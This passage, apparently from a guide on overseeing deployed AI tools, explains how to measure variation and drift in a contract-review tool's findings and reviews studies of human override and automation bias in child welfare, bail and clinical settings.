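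But some variation is a fault. If clause 14 plainly puts no limit on the buyer's liability and the tool flags it in only half of its runs, the tool is unreliable. One way to tell whether the tool or the contract is responsible is to have several lawyers independently review the contracts on which the tool's findings vary. If the lawyers also disagree, the variation probably comes from the contract, but if they all give the same answer, it comes from the tool.

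Variation can also be unfair, even in borderline cases, since two suppliers with identical clauses might get different findings. And it lets people cheat by rerunning the tool until a flag they dislike disappears, so the operator should decide the number of runs in advance and record all of them.

Deterministic serving would prevent this kind of cheating, but it would also hide which contracts are borderline, because the tool would give each contract the same finding every time. The operator could still identify borderline contracts by making small changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the schedules, and checking whether the finding changes.

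## Monitoring for drift

Once an operator knows how much its tool's findings vary between identical runs, it can start looking for *drift*, a lasting change in the findings or their accuracy. A new model version can cause drift, since even consecutive versions can differ widely, but so can events that don't change the tool itself.

A tool's inputs may change over time, which statisticians call *data drift*. If suppliers begin sending scans or moving their liability terms into schedules, a tool that used to catch 80% of bad contracts will catch fewer. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, reports that new treatment guidelines, shifts in how common a disease is, and different laboratory hardware can make a model's predictions fail in hospitals.

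What counts as a risk may also change, which is called *concept drift*. For example, a court ruling may make a previously harmless clause dangerous. The tool would keep clearing the clause, so no chart of its findings would reveal the problem.

The people who decide the right answers may change their standards too. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine developers of language-model software grade a model's answers. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Two of the developers at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more answers, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant, however, admitted to giving bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier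 ones.

The study was small and its sessions lasted at most 40 minutes, so the graders' criteria might have stopped changing with more practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the graders were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs.

For the contract tool, the graders are the lawyers whose answers the operator uses to measure recall and precision. Suppose a lawyer marks a 13-month renewal as bad in January but lets a similar one pass in June. The tool's measured recall or precision can change even though the tool and the contracts have not. An operator can detect this by mixing some of January's contracts into June's batch without telling the lawyer, then comparing the lawyer's two sets of answers.

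### The population stability index

Banks have had to look for drift without knowing the right answers for a long time. A credit scorecard might predict whether a customer will default within 12 months, so the bank has to wait a year to find out how good the prediction was. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, examine the measures that banks use in the meantime. The most popular is the *population stability index*, or PSI, which compares the share of cases in each group at two dates:

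> PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of cases in group j when the bank built the model, Pⱼ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the contract tool rates every contract as low, medium or high risk.

| Risk level | At approval | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| High | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
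| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.047 |

The usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The total here is about 0.05, so it would not trigger an alarm, even though the share of high-risk contracts has risen by 50%.

The same review describes an alternative measure, the largest relative change in any group, which here is 50%. The operator compares this figure with a limit based on how much the operator could lose. This measure would have caught the rise, but it is too sensitive to changes in small groups, because growth from 1% to 2% of cases is a 100% change.

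The rule of thumb also ignores the number of cases. With only 50 contracts, a PSI above 0.1 would occur by chance roughly one time in ten, while with 10,000, even 0.05 would almost never occur by chance. Significance tests, by contrast, can flag changes too small to matter when there are many cases. In one example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test gives a p-value of 0.0015, although few banks would care about such a change. Before looking at the data, the operator therefore has to decide how large a change matters.

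A PSI calculated from the tool's findings can't show whether the contracts became riskier or the tool became stricter. It also stays at zero if the tool flags the same share of contracts but picks the wrong ones. Calculating a PSI for inputs such as file length or the share of files that are scans helps a little, because if the inputs have also shifted, the contracts are the more likely cause.

### Rerunning a reference set

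A *reference set* is a fixed collection of cases with agreed answers, on which the operator reruns the tool to detect change. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the findings must come from the tool or from chance.

Suppose the operator reruns 200 reference contracts six months after approving the tool. Fourteen go from flagged to clear and four go the other way. The *exact McNemar test* ignores the 182 contracts whose findings stayed the same. If the tool hadn't changed, each of the other 18 would be as likely to move in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 18 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4:

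> p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

In this formula, n is the number of findings that changed (18), m is the smaller of the two counts (4), and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The result is 2 × 4,048 / 262,144, or about 0.03. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the test to compare two language models and notes that it detects differences better than a test on two separate samples, because both models get items of the same difficulty.

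The operator can't conclude anything from a p of 0.03 until it knows how much the findings vary when nothing has changed. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) warns that the McNemar test treats each outcome as fixed and so doesn't measure how much a repeated run would differ. The coin-toss reasoning works if chance affects each contract separately, but if conditions on the provider's servers lower many borderline scores together for a day, a single odd run will look like drift. Several runs at approval and several now would show whether a 14 to 4 split is unusual.

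Ordinary variation is even more likely to be mistaken for drift if the operator builds the reference set from contracts that the tool has flagged. In the earlier example of two identical runs, the first flagged 30 contracts and the second cleared 10 of them. If those 30 were the reference set, no contract could move from clear to flagged, so the split would be 10 to 0 and p would be 0.002, even though the tool had not changed.

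The test can also miss a real change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. The McNemar test gives a p of 1, which is right because the model hadn't changed. But a new version that reshuffled seven findings in the same way would also get a p of 1. The only way to catch a reshuffle is to compare the number of changed findings with the number in ordinary reruns. Two identical runs of the contract tool differed on 20 of 200 contracts, so 18 changes is not an unusual number, and only the lopsided split is suspicious.

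The operator should then read the 14 contracts that lost their flags and check them against the set's agreed answers. If all of them were sound, the tool has improved. The set also needs plenty of bad contracts. A random sample of 200 would contain about 10, so if recall fell from 80% to 60%, the tool would miss only two more of them. In a set with 100 bad contracts, it would miss 20 more.

Setting a standard before calculating the results is a sensible way to avoid arguing about them afterwards. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that chooses between options, did this when testing its fixes, requiring both a p below 0.01 and a difference of at least five percentage points. The contract tool's net loss of 10 flags in 200 is exactly five points, but its p of 0.03 would not meet that standard.

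### Control charts and cumulative sums

The operator can also follow the number of flags each week. Suppose it runs 200 contracts a week and expects 27 flags, the same 13.5% as in the thousand-contract test. A *control chart* plots the weekly count and raises an alarm when it falls outside limits that are usually three standard deviations from the expected value:

> 27 ± 3 × √(200 × 0.135 × 0.865) = 27 ± 14.5

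One standard deviation is about 4.83 flags. If the count rises to 35 and stays there, it is 1.66 standard deviations above the expected count, and the chart never raises an alarm.

A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to a 1954 paper by Page. For a rise in flags, the calculation is

> Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

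where zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which week t exceeds the expected count. The allowance k, here 0.5, removes ordinary variation, and an alarm follows when S passes a limit, here 5. Each week with 35 flags adds 1.66 − 0.5 = 1.16.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 1.16 | 2.31 | 3.47 | 4.62 | 5.78 |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm in week five. Real counts would vary around 35, so one would eventually exceed the control chart's limit, but this would take about nine weeks on average, compared with about five for the cumulative sum. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls.

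*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) explains that k and the limit set the trade-off between false alarms and delay, and it uses cumulative sums to monitor groups of patients for whom a model performs poorly. The contract tool could have a separate chart for agreements with terms in schedules. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that a cumulative sum has to restart from its initial value after an alarm. It describes a chart of weighted averages, which give recent values more weight, as more convenient.

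All of these charts are poor at detecting when the tool starts to miss more bad contracts. In a normal week the tool flags 8 of the 10 bad contracts and 19 sound ones. If its recall falls to 60%, it flags 25 contracts instead of 27, a drop of only 0.41 standard deviations. The cumulative sum for falls would take about a year on average to raise an alarm, and by then the tool would have missed about 100 more bad contracts than usual.

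### Waiting for the right answers

Operators count flags because they usually learn the truth about a new case late, if at all. An unlimited liability clause does no harm until something goes wrong, which may never happen, and an accounting fraud can stay hidden for years.

The tool's advice can also change the outcome. If a lawyer renegotiates a flagged clause, nobody learns whether the original would have caused a loss. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine. Hospitals could withhold the tool's advice for some patients and compare the results, but ethical and legal rules may not allow it.

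Experts' judgements are quicker to get than outcomes, but they may not be independent of the tool. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) compared a company's software for finding blood clots in the lungs with radiologists' reports. The radiologists wrote those reports while the software was in clinical use, so its output may have influenced them. This probably made the software look better than it was, but its performance still differed significantly from the figures in its regulatory clearance.

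If no person reads the cases, even that comparison is impossible. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI labels normal. This method is slow for contracts. If lawyers read 20 random contracts a week, they will find about one bad one a week, so they will need nearly a year to find 50 and measure recall as precisely as in the original test.

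### False alarms from repeated checks

If an operator runs a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 93%, assuming the weeks are independent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect for a common kind of test that compares recent scores with a baseline. When the test ran after every new observation, it raised an alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset. Weekly checks would raise fewer false alarms, but the risk would still grow with each check.

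One way to reduce false alarms is to require a much larger deviation before reporting a change. In their hourly checks of model services, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They made around half a million comparisons, so the usual limit of three standard deviations would have produced hundreds of false alarms. However, such a strict limit misses small changes.

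Another solution is a test that stays valid however often the operator checks the results. The operator starts with an imaginary £1 and, before each new observation, bets that the tool has changed. If it hasn't, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is at most one in 20. The operator can check every day and raise an alarm at £20.

Li used this method on AI graders. When a chatbot's scores fall, either the chatbot has become worse or its grader has become stricter. To tell which, Li had the current grader regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people had already labelled. Changes to the chatbot can't affect these items, so if their scores change, the grader has changed.

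In one experiment, Li replaced the grader Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 labelled items and one re-score for every five new cases, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and one re-score for every 20 cases, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially made the grader much harsher, the method with the smaller set wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, because the alarm for falling scores went off long before the alarm for a change in the grader.

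Human labels are expensive, so *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines a few with many labels from a model in each weekly batch. The human labels correct for the model's errors, and the risk of a false alarm stays approximately bounded however many batches the operator checks. Some methods need no human labels, but *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that they must assume the deployed model's stated confidence is accurate, an assumption that drift can make false.

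### Reference sets that age or leak

A reference set becomes outdated as suppliers' contracts change, and a court ruling can make its agreed answers wrong. The operator should therefore add new contracts and have lawyers review the old answers from time to time. When the operator replaces the set, it needs to run the same version of the tool on the old and new sets. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty between them will look like drift.

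A set of reference contracts can also leak into a provider's training data, for example if the contracts are public. The tool may then do well on them while getting worse on everything else. To check for such leaks, *Maya a1* compared every test item with the most similar item in the training data by counting shared strings of five characters. On average, only 0.1% of test items were at least half alike to their closest match, and accuracy was the same on the items with low similarity.

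Only someone with the training data can do that check. An operator that rents a model can instead include contracts signed after the model's release and see whether the tool does worse on them, although a worse result may only mean that the newer contracts are harder. Operators can also spoil a set by rewording the prompt until the tool gets the reference contracts right. Keeping part of the set out of all tuning helps prevent this.

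### What monitoring has found in practice

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 of its own algorithms on medical images, more than 10,000 times a week in total. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinic's monitoring showed the weekly number of runs falling to zero for two of them. In one case, someone had changed the description that scanners attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change in technical systems had the same effect. The clinic found both problems by counting runs, without any information about accuracy.

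A third problem took longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often produced no output, and each failure looked different. Only the annual review showed that most of the failures came from new scanners, whose images were often too large or too finely sliced for the algorithm. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to do the work without the algorithm and 19 minutes with it.

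*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a monitoring system at two NHS trusts in Britain. The researchers ran past chest X-rays through two commercial AI tools and used cumulative sum charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to see whether either tool began reporting an abnormality unusually often or rarely. The charts raised four alarms across 898 X-rays at one trust. Neither company had updated its tool, and the researchers hadn't corrected for running many charts at once, so some of the alarms may have been due to chance. At the other trust, the system deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it, so they couldn't do this analysis.

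*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a grader that checks AI-written explanations of why a viewer might like a title. Every week, at least three people labelled each of about 300 explanations. The grader passed if its agreement with the majority was no more than two standard deviations below the average person's. This range widens when people disagree more, which is fair if the cases are hard but would also happen if the people labelling them were careless.

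The grader stayed within the range throughout a five-week test, but the people reading the explanations kept finding faults that the agreement scores didn't show, such as comparisons between two stand-up specials with similar labels but very different cultural settings. Some explanations met every required criterion and were still confusing. The remedy was to change the grading instructions, which nobody could have learned from a statistical alarm.

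Many organisations do much less than this. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection.

### What a drift plan has to fix in advance

The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants wanted agreed baselines and thresholds. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* similarly recommends that monitoring have an owner and "stop rules".

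A drift plan should therefore name the measure, the threshold, the owner and the action before monitoring starts. An operator who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can always find one that the tool passes. For the contract tool, the plan might look like this.

| Measure | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts processed each day, and share "not assessed" | None processed, or more than 10% not assessed | IT manager | Find the missing files the same day and rerun them |
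| Share of contracts at each risk level, monthly | Any share changes by half | Head of contract review | Lawyers read 30 contracts from that level |
| Weekly flags | Cumulative sum above 5, in either direction | Head of contract review | Rerun the reference set |
| Reference set, three runs a month and after every version change | p below 0.01 and a change of at least five points, in at least two of the three runs | Tool's owner | Stop using the tool, return to the last approved version if available, and recheck recent contracts |
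| Lawyers' answers on old reference contracts, twice a year | More than 5% differ from the agreed answers | Chief lawyer | Revise the instructions and regrade the set |

The numbers are only examples, and an operator with more at stake would choose stricter ones. In 2024, the six large UK audit firms weren't formally measuring how their tools affected audit quality, so they would have needed to start with the first column.

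The plan should also specify how long the operator keeps its data. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that logs each input and output with the model's version. In that system, a model must have a label that includes the date of its last revalidation before doctors can use it. If a provider supplies the tool, its contract with the operator has to divide the monitoring work. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns drift tracking to developers, while the organisations that use the tool check whether it is safe in their own work. But a provider rarely learns whether the tool's findings were correct, so the operator can't leave all of the drift monitoring to it.

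Outsiders can verify some of the plan. If the operator gives its customers a hash of the plan at the start, they can later confirm that nobody has rewritten the thresholds. Anyone who receives the weekly counts can recalculate the PSI and the cumulative sums, but can't tell whether the counts are complete. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes how a customer who sees only a model's answers can test whether the model has changed. That test wouldn't show whether the tool has become less accurate. To find that out, outsiders would need either their own contracts with known answers or the reference set, which the operator has good reason to keep confidential.

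The hardest part to check is whether the owner acts on alarms, because a name in a table doesn't prove that the person reads them. A dated log of alarms and responses is better evidence, and an auditor can use the plan's false alarm rate to estimate roughly how many alarms it should contain. An operator with 40 independent charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, should log about two a year even if nothing drifts. The chance of no alarms in three years would be only about 0.2%, so an auditor who saw such a log should ask whether anyone was keeping it.

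## What it means for a finding to be open to override

A drift alarm concerns the tool as a whole and may come weeks late. In the meantime, a lawyer who thinks the tool has wrongly flagged the packaging agreement must be able to reject that one flag. An *override* is a person's decision to reject or alter a finding that takes effect and is recorded. An override button isn't enough, because a finding is open to override only if several conditions hold at once.

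| Condition | How it could fail for the packaging agreement |
|---|---|
| Authority | Only a partner may remove a flag, and the partner never reads them |
| Information | The lawyer sees the flag but not clause 14 |
| Time | The lawyer has two hours for 135 flags, less than a minute each |
| Skill | The checker is a trainee who has never negotiated a liability clause |
| No penalty | The firm questions lawyers about flags they reject but never about flags they accept |
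| Effect | The lawyer rejects the flag, but the client has already received the old list |
| Record | The software deletes the flag, so nobody can later tell that it existed |

An override changes one finding and leaves the tool as it was. If the tool misread clause 14, it will probably misread the same clause in the next contract, until someone corrects the prompt or the threshold. That correction creates a new version, which needs its own tests. Stopping the tool, for instance after it fails on the reference set, is a bigger step because it prevents all further findings. A lawyer who can only reject individual flags can't stop the tool, so someone else needs the power to do so.

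An appeal comes from the person or company the finding is about. CK, the woman who was refused a phone contract, could complain about her credit score but had to persuade someone else to change it. Appeals like this usually come after the harm is done.

### Automation bias and undue distrust

Even when all the conditions hold, people may misjudge when to override a finding. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a tool's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong finding, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held to account.

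Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% when the suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures don't show how often a real product misleads radiologists.

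The opposite mistake is to distrust a tool that is right. Researchers use the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common cause of such disuse. About seven in ten of the contract tool's flags are false, so a lawyer who has just rejected six in a row may reject the next without reading the clause.

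### Why an override rate says little

An operator might cite how often its reviewers override the tool as evidence that they think for themselves. Suppose two lawyers each review the 135 flagged contracts, of which 40 are bad and 95 are sound.

| | Lawyer A | Lawyer B | Rejecting 78 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags rejected, out of 95 | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| True flags rejected, out of 40 | 8 | 28 | 23 |
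| Total overrides | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Bad contracts still on the list | 32 | 12 | 17 |

Each lawyer overrides 78 of the flags (58%) and keeps 57 contracts on the list. Lawyer A's list contains 32 bad contracts, so review has raised its precision from 30% to 56%. Lawyer B's list contains only 12, so its precision has fallen to 21%, below the 30% expected if the 78 rejections had been chosen at random.

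Neither lawyer sees the 10 bad contracts that the tool missed. Even Lawyer A catches only 32 of the 50, a recall of 64%, compared with 80% for the tool alone. Reviewing flags can only remove contracts from the list, so it can improve precision but not recall.

The right override rate depends on the tool's precision. A perfect reviewer would reject 95 of these 135 flags, or 70%, but only 5% of the flags from a tool with 95% precision. It is more useful to measure the two kinds of mistake separately. *Undercorrection* is the share of wrong findings that the reviewer accepts, and *overcorrection* is the share of right findings that the reviewer rejects. Lawyer A's undercorrection rate is 26% and overcorrection rate is 20%, while Lawyer B's are 47% and 70%.

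To calculate these rates, the operator needs the right answers, and can get them by having other lawyers read a sample of the flagged contracts. The rates don't show whether the tool caused a mistake, since Lawyer B might have misjudged the same contracts without it. To find out, the operator has to record the lawyer's answer before showing the flag. If that answer was right and the one given after seeing the flag was wrong, the flag probably caused the mistake.

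### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

A software fault let researchers see whether professionals notice a tool's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. It marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. The county later discovered that a glitch had given the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros, which made some of the scores wrong.

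De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for calls received between January 2015 and December 2017 and compared them with what staff had seen and done. They analysed 11,802 calls, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

Staff paid attention to the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the calls it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they didn't always follow it. They investigated 66% of the calls it marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked that way by mistake.

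The pattern was clearer when scores were too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because more than half of the underscored families they investigated were then offered services, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test why the overrides worked, but they point to several likely reasons. Staff heard the call itself and had the access and time to look up the records behind the score. They had also learned to judge these cases before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

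This is good evidence that people can catch corrupted inputs when they can see the correct ones. It is weaker evidence that they can catch a model that weighs correct inputs badly, because the study's "right" score was the same model's score without the glitch. It also doesn't show that staff did better overall than the tool would have alone. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 findings and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 20 of the 50 wrong findings and 38 of the 950 right ones is ten times as likely to reject a wrong finding as a right one, but raises the number of mistakes from 50 to 68.

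### Bail decisions

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges' overrides with the algorithm alone. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States, from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges' only lawful aim was to release most people while limiting *misconduct*, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

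If a judge detains somebody, nobody learns whether that person would have misbehaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient judges' cases showed roughly how the people strict judges detained would have behaved if released. The researchers then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't look worse just for releasing more people.

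On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

Like the two lawyers, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar amounts of experience, although the better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, and the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing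 a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These results depend on a statistical extrapolation, though several alternative methods gave similar answers. The judges also worked in poor conditions for overriding a score, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Hotline staff could look into a doubtful case, and part of their job was to notice facts that the score had got wrong, whereas the judges had the difficult task of predicting what a stranger would do.

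Bail cases also show why the penalty for disagreeing with a tool matters. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime.

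Public pressure can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges followed detention recommendations much more often just before they faced re-election, then returned to normal. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. If an operator disciplines lawyers whenever a flag they rejected proves right, the lawyers will probably reject fewer flags, but their rejections won't necessarily be more accurate.

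### Reviewing a language model's advice

Language models now give advice in fluent prose, and the advice seems to help on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in recent meta-analyses, doctors using a language model did better on several diagnostic measures than doctors without one, although results varied widely between studies. The benefit may depend on the doctor's expertise. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped doctors with less experience but not specialists, and much of the gain disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

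The effect of wrong advice is clearer in experiments that plant errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for their reasoning, while the others scored 85%. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, so training alone didn't prevent the problem. Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

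In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to auditing. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. People caught about 82% of misspelled numbers and 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke a reporting rule printed on the screen. Only 21% of people accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

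Half of the participants had to enter the correct number whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, as the researchers had predicted, and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was about the same (68% compared with 66%). The extra work mainly changed which mistakes people made. That change would still be unwelcome for a contract tool, because missing a bad contract usually does more harm than reviewing a sound one unnecessarily. A firm that wants written reasons for overrides should therefore probably also ask for a short reason when a lawyer accepts a flag.

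People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, because they missed fewer errors. This may not hold for better tools, since more than half the figures in the experiment were wrong and suspicion was usually justified. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence.

### Judging first and seeing the finding second

One way to reduce automation bias is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the tool's. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. It might work because of *anchoring*, in which a number or suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. In an experiment with 312 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found that a number pulled estimates more strongly when it was shown before the relevant information than when it was shown afterwards. If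 the anchor was 100 and the true value was 200, the average results would correspond to estimates of about 151 with the anchor first and 168 with the anchor last.

Tests of the design have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. However, three versions failed in a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent, particularly among participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the designs that reduced overreliance most frustrating to use. This frustration might lead busy staff to enter a careless first answer just to reveal the tool's.

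A trial with 70 clinicians found no advantage in having them make their own assessment before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, showed some clinicians the AI's assessment before they made their own, and others afterwards. Both groups then received a summary of where they and the AI disagreed. Those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily have been chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's assessment first scored about nine points higher. Clinicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%.

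With an AI that good, clinicians lose little by relying on it. An independent first answer is most useful when the tool is wrong, so this result doesn't contradict the studies with planted errors. The trial also showed that the clinician's answer can influence the AI. The Brighter Side of News reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output covered all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, but only 3% when it answered first, even though the researchers had told it to reason independently. An operator that wants two independent opinions also has to keep the reviewer's answer from the tool.

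Another design flags the findings that reviewers should doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The study tested the two aids together, so either could have been responsible. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than real ones, many of which they would make themselves.

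*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A contract flag that cites clause 14 meets this condition, but a sepsis score doesn't.

It isn't practical for lawyers to judge all thousand contracts before seeing the tool's findings, but the firm could have them do this for a sample that mixes flagged and unflagged contracts without showing which are which. Their first answers would show what each lawyer catches unaided, and by reading unflagged contracts they might find some of the 10 that the tool missed.

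### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many laws allow governments to use algorithms provided that a person oversees the decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Those seven included the proposal for the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 now covers human oversight.

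Green starts from evidence that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice and can't reliably tell which is which. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes matters worse in two ways. It reassures the public that a flawed tool is safe, and it shifts blame from the people who chose the tool to the person told to oversee it.

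Green's example of false reassurance is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Green's example of shifting blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

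Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use a tool, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it, rather than let algorithms decide alone. If officials trust a tool only because staff will override it often, Green thinks they should improve it or drop it.

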